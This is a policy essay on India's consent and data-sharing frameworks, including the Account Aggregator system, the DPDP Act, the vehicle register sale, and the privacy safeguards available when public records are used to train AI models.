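The Reserve Bank of India (2025) reissued the binding rules for this procedure in November 2025. An aggregator may not run any other business, ask for a customer's banking password or store her financial information. NITI Aayog describes aggregators as "data blind" because they carry encrypted files they cannot read.

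The aggregator still holds the consent log, so it knows which banks Meena uses, which lenders she has approached, and when. Five loan requests in one month would suggest that a household is in financial trouble, even to someone who has never seen its bank balance.

Britain's Open Banking scheme also relies on consent, but according to NITI Aayog, the same company collects both the consent and the data. India separated the two roles, partly in the hope that specialist firms would find ways to explain requests to people who cannot easily read them, for instance by audio or through an agent. Separation also means that the company showing Meena the request has no use for her statements. However, NITI Aayog expected aggregators to keep the service cheap or free for individuals by charging the institutions that receive the data, and an aggregator that depends on lenders' fees has little commercial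 reason to help customers refuse.

### What the consent artefact controls

The table shows the main fields of the artefact, with the values that Meena's loan application might contain.

| Field | Meena's application | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | This lender only | Another company using her approval |
| Purpose | Assessing her loan application | The lender using her statements for marketing |
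| Data type | Bank account details and transactions | Access to her pension or insurance records |
| Period | The last 14 months | A search through ten years of spending |
| Frequency | Once | Repeated checks on her account |
| Expiry | One month after approval | The lender using an old approval next year |
| Storage life | One month | The lender keeping the statements indefinitely |

The 14-month and one-month limits come from a template in Sahamati's *Fair Use Explained* (2025). Sahamati is the aggregators' industry body, and the Reserve Bank recognised it as their official self-regulator in June 2026. The template is less strict about the type of data and lets a lender ask for data on shares, mutual funds and sales-tax returns as well as bank accounts.

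The technical specification is much looser. *RBI AA Swagger* (itsbalamurali, 2019), a copy of the 2019 version posted by a GitHub user, accepts "INF", presumably short for infinite, as a value for both frequency and storage life. A consent artefact that let a lender check an account without limit and keep the data forever would have been technically valid. The artefact records whatever terms the lender proposes and the customer approves, so somebody else has to decide which terms are reasonable.

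The Reserve Bank's list of compulsory fields covers the customer's identity, the type of information, the purpose, the recipients, the creation and expiry dates, and an address to notify whenever someone uses the artefact. The period, frequency and storage life come instead from the technical specification, which the Reserve Bank says it "expects" regulated firms to adopt. Some of Meena's most useful protections therefore depend on a technical standard and an industry template.

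Lenders often want a second consent to monitor a borrower's account while she repays. Sahamati's *Fair Use in the AA Ecosystem* (2024) says that lenders must configure their own systems to fetch this data only while a loan is active. They must also offer the option to revoke consent to anyone whose application fails or who repays early. If the lender rejects Meena, her monitoring consent can remain valid until she revokes it or it expires. Until then, only the lender's own software prevents further checks on her account.

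The aggregator must let a customer revoke all or part of her consent at any time. It then sends a new consent artefact to her bank, which stops supplying the data no longer covered. Revoking consent does not retrieve statements that the lender has already received.

### After the lender has the data

Encryption protects Meena's statements only in transit. Once the lender decrypts them, it has ordinary files that an employee can copy into a spreadsheet or send to a colleague in marketing. The Reserve Bank forbids a lender to use or disclose the data except as the consent artefact specifies, but the artefact cannot enforce this rule or delete a file when the month is up.

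Compliance therefore depends on inspection. The Reserve Bank's directions require outside auditors to examine an aggregator's systems at least once every two years. This audit does not cover the lender, which, unlike the aggregator, can read the statements.

Critics and supporters agree about this weakness. Jain, in *Strengthening the account aggregator ecosystem*, concluded that the framework concentrates on making aggregators robust and neglects the other parties. The companion study for the Internet Democracy Project, an Indian research group, had examined the aggregators' test apps, privacy policies and terms of use. Rahul Matthan, a lawyer who has worked on India's digital infrastructure, often praises aggregators as an example of building legal rules into software. In *Give the account aggregator system a privacy upgrade* (2024), he proposed extending this approach with software that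 would enforce the privacy law on companies that receive data through the network.

A further problem is that a lender can, within a month, turn Meena's statements into a credit score, an income estimate and a flag for late payments, then delete the statements and keep the results. NITI Aayog classed credit scores as "derived data" and left the rules for sharing them to later guidelines. It was mainly concerned that sharing them might reveal a company's proprietary methods, and said less about what the scores reveal about the customer.

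Some evidence suggests that the industry's limits change behaviour. Sahamati reported that monthly data fetches fell by 22.5 per cent while consents kept growing, and credited its fair-use standards. This is plausible, because a lender that follows a one-time template has no reason to return for more data. But Sahamati helped develop the standards and also produced the figures, and a fall in fetches does not show what lenders do with the files they already have.

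### How many people use the system, and what they understand

By 2 September 2026 people had given consent more than 500 million times and linked over 310 million accounts through the Account Aggregator system, according to Sahamati's *Account Aggregator Crosses 500 Million Consents* (2026). Institutions had fetched data more than 6 billion times, or about 12 times for each consent. In the year to March 2026, lenders used the system to make 36.8 million loans worth 3.82 trillion rupees, an average of about 104,000 rupees each. These loans made up 8.4 per cent of the value of lending to individuals and small businesses. The Department of Financial Services, part of the finance ministry, also publishes usage figures, but it takes them from Sahamati.

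Consents greatly outnumber the products that result from them. At the rate Sahamati reported earlier, 21 million a month, people would approve about 250 million consents in a year. The system supported only 37.6 million financial products and services in the year to March 2026. Part of the gap arises because some loans need two or more consents and some people link their accounts just to track their spending. But the gap also suggests that many people share their financial history with a lender and receive nothing in return.

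There is much less evidence about what people understand. CGAP, a research partnership housed at the World Bank, surveyed about 2,000 smartphone users between November 2023 and January 2024. CGAP's *Trust and Awareness Will Be Key for Open Finance Adoption in India* found that aggregator users were financially savvy and made frequent digital payments. That may no longer describe the typical user, because the number of linked accounts has grown about eightfold from 39 million in December 2023.

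CGAP and Sahamati surveyed another 1,860 smartphone users in late 2024. Among those who had not used an aggregator when borrowing, 30 per cent had heard of the system (CGAP, 2025). Awareness had risen since the first survey, but having heard of aggregators does not mean understanding a consent request. Both surveys covered only smartphone users, so they left out many of the poorest households. About a quarter of Indian households had no access to a smartphone at the time of the first survey.

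Ashwini Kumar Tewari, a managing director of State Bank of India, said in December 2025 that customers mostly skip the fine print and frequently agree to terms they have not understood, according to Rediff Money's *SBI MD* (2025). He also objected to aggregators obtaining a single consent for all financial products, which, if common, would defeat the purpose of having separate fields. His bank is India's largest and holds records that smaller lenders want, so he has a commercial reason to criticise the system, but most people who use apps will recognise the behaviour he described.

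A better test would be to ask borrowers, a day after they approve a request, who has their data, what it covers and when access ends. If most could not answer, they would not have understood what they agreed to, even if the consent artefact recorded it well.

### Whether a borrower can refuse

Defenders of the system compare it with earlier practice, when a borrower signed general terms and conditions or handed over her password, and either way had no list of who could see what. Hariharan (2022), in *How India is Reimagining Consent to Empower People*, argued that aggregators give people more control over their financial data and more insight into how companies use it, though he thought the system was still in its infancy. Defenders can also point out that first-time borrowers received 18.2 per cent of the loans, according to Sahamati, which would be nearly 7 million loans in a year. Some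 of these borrowers would have found a lender anyway, but probably not all of them.

Critics reply that a clear request does not help someone who has little choice but to agree. Under the 2019 specification, Meena chooses which accounts to share, but the lender proposes the purpose, the period and how long the data may be stored. If she declines these terms, the lender can refuse her the loan. Jain and a colleague, Kovacs, had earlier argued that data protection should learn from feminist debates about sexual consent, which have long dealt with agreement given under pressure.

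The critics are right that borrowers cannot freely refuse to share their data, at least when they badly need the loan. This is a reason to set limits that apply whatever the borrower agrees to, such as Sahamati's one-month storage rule, provided that someone checks that lenders obey them. It is not a reason to return to printouts and shared passwords, when borrowers faced the same pressure and had even less information. NITI Aayog had already accepted in 2020 that "consent alone cannot be the only backstop" against misuse, and it expected a data protection authority to provide the other safeguards.

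People are under the most pressure to agree when the service comes from the state. Meena can try another lender, but a family that depends on subsidised grain can get it only from the food department.

### When the DPDP Act requires consent

Once the main duties in the DPDP Act begin in May 2027, Section 6 will set the standard for consent in every sector. Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and given through a clear affirmative action, according to IAPP's *Operational impacts of India's DPDPA*. A pre-ticked box will not be enough. The section also limits consent to the data necessary for the stated purpose. The Act gives the example of a medical app that asks a user for access to her phone contacts. Even if she agrees, her consent does not cover the contacts, because the app does not need them to provide medical advice.

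This limit would help Meena even though she cannot realistically refuse. If the lender demanded her insurance records, she could agree, take the loan, and argue later that the lender did not need them. In a dispute, the company must prove that it gave proper notice and obtained valid consent.

Section 6 also lets people withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. The company must then stop processing the data within a reasonable time and erase it, unless a law requires the company to keep it. But the person bears the consequences of withdrawing, and withdrawal does not affect the legality of earlier processing.

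Section 7 lists "legitimate uses" that do not need consent, including medical emergencies, disasters, compliance with court orders and certain employment purposes. For public data, the most important is the provision on state benefits. A government body may process personal data to provide a subsidy, benefit, service, certificate, licence or permit in either of two situations:

- The person has previously consented to the state using her data for any such benefit.
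- The data is already in a state database or register that the central government has officially designated for this purpose.

Suppose a widow consented to the use of her data when she applied for a ration card. Under the first condition, the state could use the same data to decide whether she qualifies for a pension, without asking her again. This could save her a day of queuing, but it also treats permission for one purpose as permission for many, which purpose limitation should prevent. The second condition does not require any prior consent.

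Welfare departments have good reason not to ask people to consent to checks. Almost nobody would refuse if it meant losing food, so the consent would be meaningless. But when the state drops consent it needs another way to protect people, and Section 7 offers only the standards that the government sets for its own processing. Chakravarty (2026), in *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law*, criticised the Act for letting the state process data without consent, and framed this as a problem of proportionality. Athar, Gosain and colleagues (2025) also raised concerns about the Act's exemptions for government in *Nobody should control the end user*, a study of Indian internet users' awareness of privacy.

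Section 7 allows processing to "provide or issue" a benefit, but it is unclear whether this covers processing to take one away. NIRMAL, the planned registry of ration beneficiaries, will need to process data for both purposes. A department would probably argue that it cannot provide grain to the right people without removing the wrong ones. A family whose ration card was cancelled could reply that the government used the family's data to deny a benefit, which the section does not mention.

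India's most carefully engineered consent system protects people when a lender wants their data, but a welfare department can often get it without their consent. A lender can already get a shopkeeper's sales-tax returns from the state through an aggregator if she approves, and Sahamati wants to add income-tax and provident-fund records. When one government department wants her data from another to run a benefit scheme, she may not be asked for approval.

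### Registering consent managers without a regulator

The DPDP Act extends the aggregator model beyond finance through registered consent managers. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva explains that these companies must act on behalf of the person giving consent. Rijo contrasts them with the tools behind European cookie banners, which work for the website that installs them.

SFLC.in's *The ABDM's Decentralized and Patient-Centric Consent Management Architecture* describes how India's national digital health programme adopted DEPA's model, in which patients allow or deny access case by case through consent managers that cannot view or store the records. IT for Change's *Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture* (2021) noted that the government had also proposed the model for telecommunications.

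Applicants to become consent managers must be incorporated in India and have a net worth of at least 20 million rupees. Under Rule 4, *Registration and obligations of Consent Manager*, the Board may make inquiries and must then either register the applicant and publish its details or reject it. But the Board still had no members when applications opened on the government's new website, and there were no public reports of an appointment or registration by early December, so apparently nobody could approve an application.

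The delay does little immediate harm, because people cannot use consent managers under the Act until May 2027, but it shortens the time available to prepare. An account aggregator that wins initial approval from the Reserve Bank has up to twelve months to build its platform and show that it is ready. Even if the Board had registered a consent manager on the first day, it would have had only six months before the wider duties began.

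The two systems also overlap. LiveLaw's *One Function, Two Rulebooks* (2026) describes account aggregators and consent managers as controlling access to the same data while having to meet different requirements. If the regulators do not coordinate, a company could register under whichever system is easier to enter. Both already require at least 20 million rupees in capital, so which is easier will depend on how thoroughly each regulator examines applicants.

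### Withdrawing consent after a model has been trained

Suppose Meena's lender trains a model on the statements of a million borrowers, including hers, to predict who will repay. The Reserve Bank's rule allows the lender to use her statements only for the purpose stated in the consent artefact. Her consent to the assessment of her own loan probably does not cover building a product to assess other people's loans, but an outsider would struggle to find out that the lender had done this.

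If Meena then revokes her consent, her bank stops sending data. Under the DPDP Act, the lender would have to erase her statements unless another law required it to keep them. Erasing them would not change the trained model, and the Act does not mention trained models. The lender could argue that the training was lawful at the time and that the model contains no personal data, while Meena could argue that the lender is still benefiting from her data. The Board or a court will have to settle this.

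The most reliable remedy is to train the model again without her records, which may be expensive. A developer can reduce the cost by dividing the million borrowers into, say, 100 groups of 10,000, training a separate model on each and averaging their predictions. If Meena withdraws, the developer retrains only her group's model, using 1 per cent of the data. The saving shrinks quickly as more people withdraw. If 100 people picked at random withdrew together, the developer would have to retrain about 63 of the 100 models, and if 500 withdrew, nearly all of them. Each model also learns from less data, which may make its predictions worse.

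Developers can also try to adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on a particular record. This takes less computation than retraining, but it is difficult to prove that the record no longer affects the model.

For a credit model, retraining on a schedule would be more practical, since lenders have to update these models anyway as the economy changes. A lender could rebuild its model every six months without the data of anyone who had withdrawn consent, so nobody's data would influence a model for more than about six months after they withdrew. The lender would have to explain this before asking for consent. It should also ask for permission to train on borrowers' data separately from the loan application, so that refusing doesn't affect the application.

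If Meena withdrew her data, the model could still score her the next time she applied, whether or not her statements had helped to train it. If many small traders withdrew, the model might even become less accurate for traders as a group. A borrower worried about an unfair refusal needs a way to challenge the decision, and withdrawing her data does not give her one.

People have even less control over records that a department uses under Section 7. If the data came from a designated state register, they may never have given any consent that they could withdraw. Any limit on using their records to train a model has to come from the rules on releasing public data or from the separate version of DEPA that covers AI training.

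## Deciding whether public records may train AI models

A ministry that holds millions of records can expect requests from companies, universities and other departments that want to train AI models on them. It can refuse, publish only totals, release the records without names, let developers train models inside a secure computing environment, or license the data for a fee. India's transport ministry licensed its data years before AI training became a common reason for such requests, and it never recovered the copy it had supplied.

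### The sale of the vehicle register

The Ministry of Road Transport and Highways runs two national databases, Vahan for vehicle registrations and Sarathi for driving licences. By July 2019 they held about 250 million registrations and 150 million licences, according to the minister's written answer in Rajya Sabha's *National Register on Transport* (2019).

In September 2014 the ministry sold a copy of the registration data, apparently without owners' personal details, to a small company called Fast Lane Automotive for 10 million rupees a year. The Wire, a news site, reconstructed the deal from government files. The company had proposed the sale, and the ministry held no tender. Officials took the price from a British contract worth £96,000 a year before tax. The ministry had digitised the records of only 49 million vehicles by then, so the company paid about a fifth of a rupee for each.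 The National Informatics Centre, which ran the databases, raised security and privacy objections months after the ministry had signed. Fast Lane's turnover rose from 225,000 rupees to 37 million within a year. The company denied any impropriety, and The Wire found nothing illegal.

The Reporters' Collective (2021) reports that Fast Lane soon gave samples of the data to a German firm as part of a separate deal, and that the foreign side refused to delete them after the deal fell through. The ministry cut off Fast Lane's supply in February 2016, months after it learned of this.

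In March 2019 the ministry offered bulk data to everyone under its Bulk Data Sharing Policy. A company could buy selected fields of the registration data for 30 million rupees, and a university could buy them for 500,000. The amount sold under this policy is less clear than press coverage suggests. In July 2019 the minister reported 650 million rupees in revenue and said 119 bodies, 87 of them private, had access. The Quint's *Ola, SBI & 140 Other Firms Bought Data of 25 Crore Cars* reported that 142 buyers paid 680 million rupees between 2014 and 2019. By February 2021, according to Business Insider India's *Centre earned ₹100 crores by sharing vehicle registration data with companies*, the total was 1.11 billion rupees from 170 recipients, including BMW, Axis Bank and law enforcement agencies.

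However, Internet Freedom Foundation's *Bulk data sharing policy scrapped is an incremental victory* quotes minutes from June 2020 in which officials recorded only one request under the 2019 policy, which the ministry had not accepted. The Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the ministry to explain the discrepancy. One likely explanation is that most of the money came from customers who paid to look up records through a connection to the databases. Revenue grew by about 460 million rupees between the minister's two answers, equal to about 15 bulk sales at the official price, but the minutes rule out such sales for most of that period. The best-documented bulk sale is therefore the 2014 contract, which the ministry signed before it had any published policy.

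The ministry knew that removing names would not make the data anonymous. In its policy, it acknowledged the risk of "triangulation", in which someone combines several datasets to identify a person, but it left buyers to prevent this. The bulk data included chassis numbers, which are unique to each vehicle. An insurer or garage that already had a customer's name and chassis number could find that customer's record with one query.

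The ministry also let anyone look up a vehicle owner's name on its website. During the violence in Delhi in February 2020, unverified reports claimed that attackers had used the service to find vehicles belonging to religious minorities. The ministry scrapped the bulk policy on 4 June 2020, and an official told Deccan Herald that it did so because of privacy and possible misuse of personal information. In February 2021 the minister told parliament that the government had no plan to make companies delete the data they had.

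The 2020 decision therefore stopped future sales but did nothing about copies already sold. The Foundation had proposed that every recipient sign an affidavit of deletion, countersigned by its auditors. That would have been worth trying for copies held in spreadsheets, but it would not have worked for models already trained on the data.

MoRTH's *Policy for Data Sharing from the National Transport Repository* (2025) sets the ministry's current rules for data on 390 million vehicles and 220 million licences, along with traffic fines, accidents and road tolls. Researchers and companies can get aggregated or anonymised data. The ministry provides bulk copies only in exceptional cases, on a password-protected hard drive or over a secure link. Government bodies that connect to the database instead lose access after a year unless they reapply with a new security audit. Expiring access is much safer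 because the ministry can't revoke data it has already handed over on a hard drive.

### The 2022 plan to license public data

Less than two years after the transport ministry dropped its policy, the IT ministry proposed licensing government data in general. Its draft *India Data Accessibility & Use Policy*, published on 21 February 2022, would have let the government license and sell public data to companies. The draft's objectives were mainly commercial, according to The Hindu's *Understanding the Draft India Data Accessibility & Use Policy, 2022*. The Internet Freedom Foundation objected that departments could pool their records into "360° profiles" of citizens, that a revenue target would encourage them to share too much, and that India had no data protection law to limit the damage.

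In May the government published a replacement draft, MeitY's *National Data Governance Framework Policy* (2022). It covered only non-personal data and dropped the plan to sell it, Deccan Herald reported. This change was still in place in March 2025, when a minister told parliament that the government's new AI data platform existed to provide access to non-personal data, "and not monetisation", according to Rajya Sabha's *Monetisation of Non-Personal Data* (2025).

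No longer charging for the data removed a reason to release it carelessly, but people can still be identified from it just as easily.

### Five ways to answer a request

Suppose a company asks a state health department for the hospital records of two million patients, to train a model that predicts who will need to return within a month.

If the department refuses, it exposes no new data. Refusal fails when another body holds a copy, or when a senior official overrules it, as the transport ministry did when its own staff and the National Informatics Centre opposed giving Fast Lane a free extension. Refusal can also harm patients, because the company may train its model on American hospital records and sell it in India anyway, where it will probably work less well.

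Publishing totals exposes much less than releasing records, but totals for small groups can still reveal information about individuals. If a hospital reports that 12 staff members had HIV in June and that 11 of them joined before June, and only one person joined that month, her colleagues can work out that she has HIV. The department can refuse to publish small counts or add random noise to them. Totals may be enough to train a model that forecasts demand for hospital beds, but a model that predicts individual readmissions has to be trained on individual patients' records.

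De-identified records give the developer one row for each patient, without a name, address or Aadhaar number. But a combination of ordinary facts can still identify someone. Suppose each row includes the admission date, sex, year of birth and one of 500 postal codes. With 80 possible birth years, there are 29.2 million combinations for two million patients. If patients were spread evenly, about 93 per cent of them would be the only person with their combination. Real patients cluster, so the true share would be lower, but a neighbour who knows when a woman went into hospital would often be able to find her row and read her diagnosis. If the department gives only the month, a ten-year age band and one of 30 districts, there are 5,760 combinations and about 350 patients in each. This makes the records much safer but less useful for training.

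IIM Bangalore's guidelines on non-personal data would let the government share everything except "high risk" datasets. This is a reasonable starting point, but a dataset's risk depends on what other data people can combine with it, and that changes after release. Language models have probably already increased this risk by making records easier to search and compare.

A licence might give the developer fuller records under a contract that limits what it does with them. The licence fails if nobody checks that the developer complies, or if the data reaches someone who never signed the contract, as Fast Lane's samples did. A department can sue a company for breach, but the patients' records will still be on somebody else's computers.

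In a secure environment, the developer sends its code to the data and never receives the records. Only the finished model leaves. Of the five options, this best combines privacy and usefulness for a model that has to learn from individual records, but the model can still reveal personal information from them.

### What a trained model can reveal

Membership inference is a kind of leak in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models are often more confident about examples they have already seen. The University of Washington's *Preserving the privacy of AI training data* describes an attack that uses this tendency. The attacker trains a second model to estimate how confident the target model would have to be about a given record for that record to be likely to have come from its training data. The attacker then queries the target and compares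 its actual confidence with that estimate. Against an image classifier trained on a standard collection of photographs, 97 per cent of the records that the attack flagged were training data.

That figure depends on how many of the candidates were in the training data. If half of them were, a flag multiplies the odds that a record is a member by about 32. Someone with a 1 per cent chance of being in the data would have a chance of about 25 per cent after being flagged. This is still a serious leak if, say, the training set contained only tuberculosis patients, because membership would reveal the diagnosis. Hospital records are also very different from photographs, so a department would have to run the attack on its own model to learn the risk.

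A generative model can also reproduce its training data outright. Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book. Popular novels appear in many places online, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. A hospital record might appear only once, but the details of a household receiving rations could appear in every monthly extract for five years, or 60 near-identical copies. Removing duplicates before training is a simple precaution that a department could require.

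### Contracts and clean rooms

India's consent framework, DEPA, now has a version for AI training, developed mainly by iSPIRT, a volunteer technology group that helped design much of the country's digital infrastructure. Sundaram, Vaswani and colleagues proposed it as a technical complement to privacy law. Unlike the version for lending, it covers bulk, de-identified datasets under contracts between institutions, so individual patients would not necessarily be asked to approve the use of their data.

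It combines electronic contracts, confidential clean rooms and differential privacy. iSPIRT's *DEPA-Training* describes a clean room as an isolated computing environment that can prove cryptographically that nobody has tampered with it. For the hospital records, the process would work roughly like this:

1. The health department and the company sign an electronic contract that specifies the data, the training code and the privacy limit.
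2. The department encrypts the records and keeps the key.
3. The clean room's processor produces a signed statement of exactly which software it is running.
4. If the statement matches the contract, the department's system releases the key, and the clean room decrypts the records and trains the model.
5. The model leaves the clean room, the records do not, and a log remains for auditors.

iSPIRT's *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy* argues that this lets institutions allow training without giving up control of their data. That is a real advance on the Fast Lane contract, under which the ministry could only hope that its customer behaved. It would help with lending too, where, as iSPIRT concedes, "today there are no technical means to ensure that consent is respected" after a lender has received the data.

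The clean room's guarantee depends on processors called trusted execution environments. According to *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024), these let customers use a cloud provider's machines without trusting its software. They are less reliable against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from such processors using a device that sits between the processor and its memory and costs less than 1,000 dollars. A department should therefore ask which chip the servers use and who can enter the server room.

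A clean room also enforces only what the contract contains, so it won't block a harmful purpose or a weak privacy limit that officials have approved. The system isn't ready for sensitive records yet. The published code, iSPIRT's *DEPA for Training*, carries a warning that it is a work in progress and should not be used in production.

### Choosing epsilon

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the finished model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them includes a certain patient. A training method satisfies differential privacy if, for every possible set of results,

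Pr[result from D] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result from D′]

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number that the department can fix in the contract. With a small epsilon, the model would have turned out much the same without her, so studying it tells an attacker little about her.

The formula also ensures that no attack can multiply an attacker's odds that she is in the data by more than e^ε. Suppose the attacker starts out believing there is a 1 per cent chance that she is, which is odds of 1 to 99, or 0.0101. With an epsilon of 1, the odds can rise to at most 0.0275, a probability of 2.7 per cent. With an epsilon of 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the odds can reach 30 to 1, a probability of 97 per cent.

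| Attacker's starting belief | Highest belief at epsilon 1 | At epsilon 4 | At epsilon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 36% | 97% |
| 10% | 23% | 86% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 73% | 98% | 99.97% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks are usually less successful. Engineers can reasonably defend an epsilon of 8 because it still makes known attacks much harder. But the department then relies on attacks not improving, and differential privacy was attractive mainly because it removed that reliance.

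Developers train a model this way with an algorithm that limits how much any single record can change the model at each step, then adds random noise. The guarantee usually has a second number, delta, a small allowance for the privacy limit failing, which developers normally set well below one divided by the number of people in the data. Google's *JAX Privacy*, a software library for this kind of training, tells users to expect longer training and some loss of accuracy, which it says is negligible in most cases. The loss tends to be greater for small datasets and rare groups, because the noise hides patterns that only a few people share. A department's model may therefore work worst for a small tribal community or for patients with an uncommon disease.

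Two details of the contract can make a low epsilon misleading. The first is whether the limit applies to each record or to all the records of a person or family. If it applies to each record, and a family appears in 12 monthly ration records, an epsilon of 1 per record can amount to 12 for the family. The second is how often the department releases a model. In the simplest calculation, the epsilons of successive releases are added together, so if a department rebuilds its model every six months with an epsilon of 1, the total for long-standing patients reaches 8 after four years. More precise accounting gives a somewhat lower total, but the department still needs an overall limit and someone who can refuse further releases once it is reached.

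Differential privacy also protects people only from the consequences of their own records being in the data. If a model learns that patients from a certain slum often miss appointments, a hospital can use that against every patient from there, including those whose records were never in the training set. Differential privacy gives no protection if the developer leaves out the noise. Most training software is designed for an honest operator, so the clean room's check on which code is running matters as much as the mathematics.

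### What AIKosh holds and who checks it

Most public data for AI in India follows the simpler route of publishing non-personal or de-identified files. The main platform for this is AIKosh, run by the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme approved in March 2024 with 103.7 billion rupees over five years. AIKosh opened in March 2025 with just over 300 datasets. PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) reports 7,541 datasets by 10 February 2026, and PIB reported more than 9,500 only days later. Sachdeva's *Accessing AI Data* reports 13,970 datasets and 329 models by 2 August, with 26,951 registered users and 55,706 downloads, or about four downloads per dataset.

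AIKosh's *User Manual* explains how datasets are approved and shared. A contributor uploads a file and chooses a licence and a level of access. An administrator at the contributor's organisation approves publication, and then the platform's team does the same. Any registered user can download an open dataset, the contributor approves each download of a restricted one, and a private dataset stays with the contributor. In its *Expressions of Interest (EOI) for AIKosh Partners for Dataset Contributions* (2025), IndiaAI told companies and universities that only non-personal, anonymised datasets were eligible, and promised "backend validation" of quality and compliance.

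AIKosh's *Terms of Use* are less reassuring. Contributors are solely responsible for what they upload, the platform gives no warranties, and it "does not actively pre-screen Content". This wording may be a legal precaution, since the manual describes a review. But the review must be brief, because the catalogue grew by an average of 37 datasets a day between February and August 2026. Many probably came from existing government portals, and a table of district rainfall needs little scrutiny. But a file of anonymised hospital scans needs a specialist to try to identify patients in it, which nobody can do for 37 files a day.

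AIKosh offers contributors toolkits to improve a dataset before they upload it, and the manual mentions anonymisation tools, but contributors can skip the toolkit step. If a file later turns out to identify people, AIKosh can remove it from the site but not from the computers of those who downloaded it. Contributors can see who has downloaded their files, so they at least know whom to contact.

Sachdeva recommended a team of specialists to check quality. The money might come from the mission's budget, which allocates about 2 billion rupees to the datasets platform and 205 million, or 0.2 per cent of the total, to "Safe & Trusted AI". A small red team that tries to re-identify people in each sensitive dataset before publication would cost a tiny fraction of what the mission spends on computing.

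### Public data, research and the privacy law

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which the government published in November 2025, encourage companies to publish transparency reports, audit their algorithms and certify their own compliance, according to the law firm JSA (2025). They leave two questions about personal data to the implementation of the DPDP Act: whether developers should have an exemption for training on publicly available data, and whether consent and purpose limitation can work with the way people now build AI.

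The Act already answers part of the first question. It does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, or that someone else has published because a law required it (EY, 2025). This exemption has a large effect on welfare records. The National Food Security Act of 2013 requires states to publish the list of households entitled to subsidised grain, so that neighbours can spot fraud and omissions. A company could probably train a model on those lists without asking anyone or owing any duty under the DPDP Act. The people listed are poor, had no choice about appearing, and would be surprised to learn that a lender was using the list to judge them.

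A government body that did the same would still have to pass the constitutional proportionality test, regardless of the DPDP Act's exemptions. States could also reduce the problem by showing each list only to people in the same village or ward. Data that leaked, or that officials posted online without a legal duty to do so, falls outside the exemption, so a developer who collects records from the web needs to know why each one was online.

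The Act also exempts processing necessary for research, archiving or statistics, if it follows the standards in the Second Schedule of the DPDP Rules and nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person. The Act does not define research. A university studying readmission rates clearly qualifies. A company training a commercial model could argue that it does too, since training produces model weights without anyone making a decision about a patient in the data.

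The argument becomes much weaker when the same department runs the finished model on the same patients. Their records would then have helped decide their own treatment, which the exemption excludes. Until the Data Protection Board or a court settles the point, a careful department would approve training for research only and require a new legal basis before anyone uses the model on real cases. Otherwise the exemption would let almost any AI project avoid the Act by calling its first stage research.

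### Fingerprints, iris scans and faces

The Aadhaar Act is much stricter about biometrics. Section 29 prohibits anyone from sharing core biometric information "for any reason whatsoever", or using it for any purpose except generating Aadhaar numbers and authentication. A person cannot waive this ban by consenting. Core biometrics are fingerprints, iris scans and anything that regulations add. Face photographs are biometric information under the Act but not core biometrics, so unless regulations add them, only the weaker rules for other identity information apply to them.

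UIDAI has tested outside developers' software on anonymised biometric data without sharing the data with them. In March 2025, UIDAI and the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad opened a competition for fingerprint-matching programs, with prizes worth 770,000 rupees. It tested whether the programs could match a print taken from a child aged between five and ten with a print of the same finger taken five to ten years later. A teenager whose old print no longer matches may fail authentication. UIDAI says it received 2,106 applications, selected three for the final evaluation and gave first place to Neurotechnology, a Lithuanian company.

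UIDAI then held similar competitions for face and iris matching between December 2025 and February 2026. It said the tests used large, anonymised datasets in a "controlled execution environment". The three announcements describe testing, but none mentions developers training a model on the data.

UIDAI deserves credit for bringing the software to the data, because keeping the data in-house provided most of the protection. Anonymising fingerprints protects people less than anonymising most records, since a fingerprint without a name still identifies its owner to anyone who has another copy of it. UIDAI called the dataset "field-collected" but did not explain whether the children's prints came from Aadhaar enrolments or from a separate collection. If they came from enrolments, Section 29 would allow the tests only if improving a matching program counts as using the data for authentication.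 UIDAI has a reasonable case for this, since the competition measured one-to-one matching. That case would be harder to make for training a general face-recognition model, which a buyer could use to search crowds.

### Taiwan's ruling on health insurance records

Taiwan's Constitutional Court has ruled on the reuse of public records. The country's compulsory health insurance covers almost the whole population, and for years the insurer had supplied coded claims data to researchers. Several citizens asked the insurer to stop using their records for anything except insurance, and it refused. In Judgment No. 13 of 2022, delivered on 12 August, the court upheld the general rule that lets public bodies and academic institutions use data for research if nobody can identify individuals from the results. But it found the protections inadequate because the law did not provide for independent supervision,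 set clear rules for storing the records and passing them to others, or give people a way to opt out.

The court gave the legislature three years to correct this and ruled that if no new law was in place by then, people could demand an end to the reuse of their records. India's Supreme Court added no such fallback in 2018 when it suggested that people enrolled before the Aadhaar Act should be able to leave the scheme.

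An opt-out can bias research, because the people who leave may differ from those who stay. If many patients with psychiatric illnesses withdraw, a model trained on the remaining records will work less well for such patients. The Taiwanese court accepted that drawback. India's research exemption instead removes the right to withdraw, along with the Act's other protections, so a patient who objects to the use of her hospital records has to persuade the department itself.

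## Testing automated matching before it cancels benefits or services

The research exemption no longer applies once officials use software to make decisions about named people. In the Indian cases that have caused the most trouble, the software only compared two records and estimated whether they belonged to the same person. Officials acted on the estimate, and when it was wrong, someone lost a food ration, a phone number or a vote. A department can estimate how often such errors will happen before it cancels anything. The main expense is paying staff to visit people.

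### Who bears each error

A false match links the records of two different people, while a false non-match fails to link two records of the same person. Which error hurts an innocent person depends on what the system is for.

| System | Result of a false match | Result of a false non-match |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint check at a ration shop | An impostor collects the grain | A genuine customer goes home without it |
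| Search for ration cards held by car owners | A poor family loses its card over a stranger's car | A car owner keeps a card |
| Search for one face on too many SIM cards | A subscriber must prove who she is or lose her number | A fraudster keeps his SIM cards |
| Check of a voter's father against an old voter list | Someone with no such father passes | A genuine voter must prove her right to vote |

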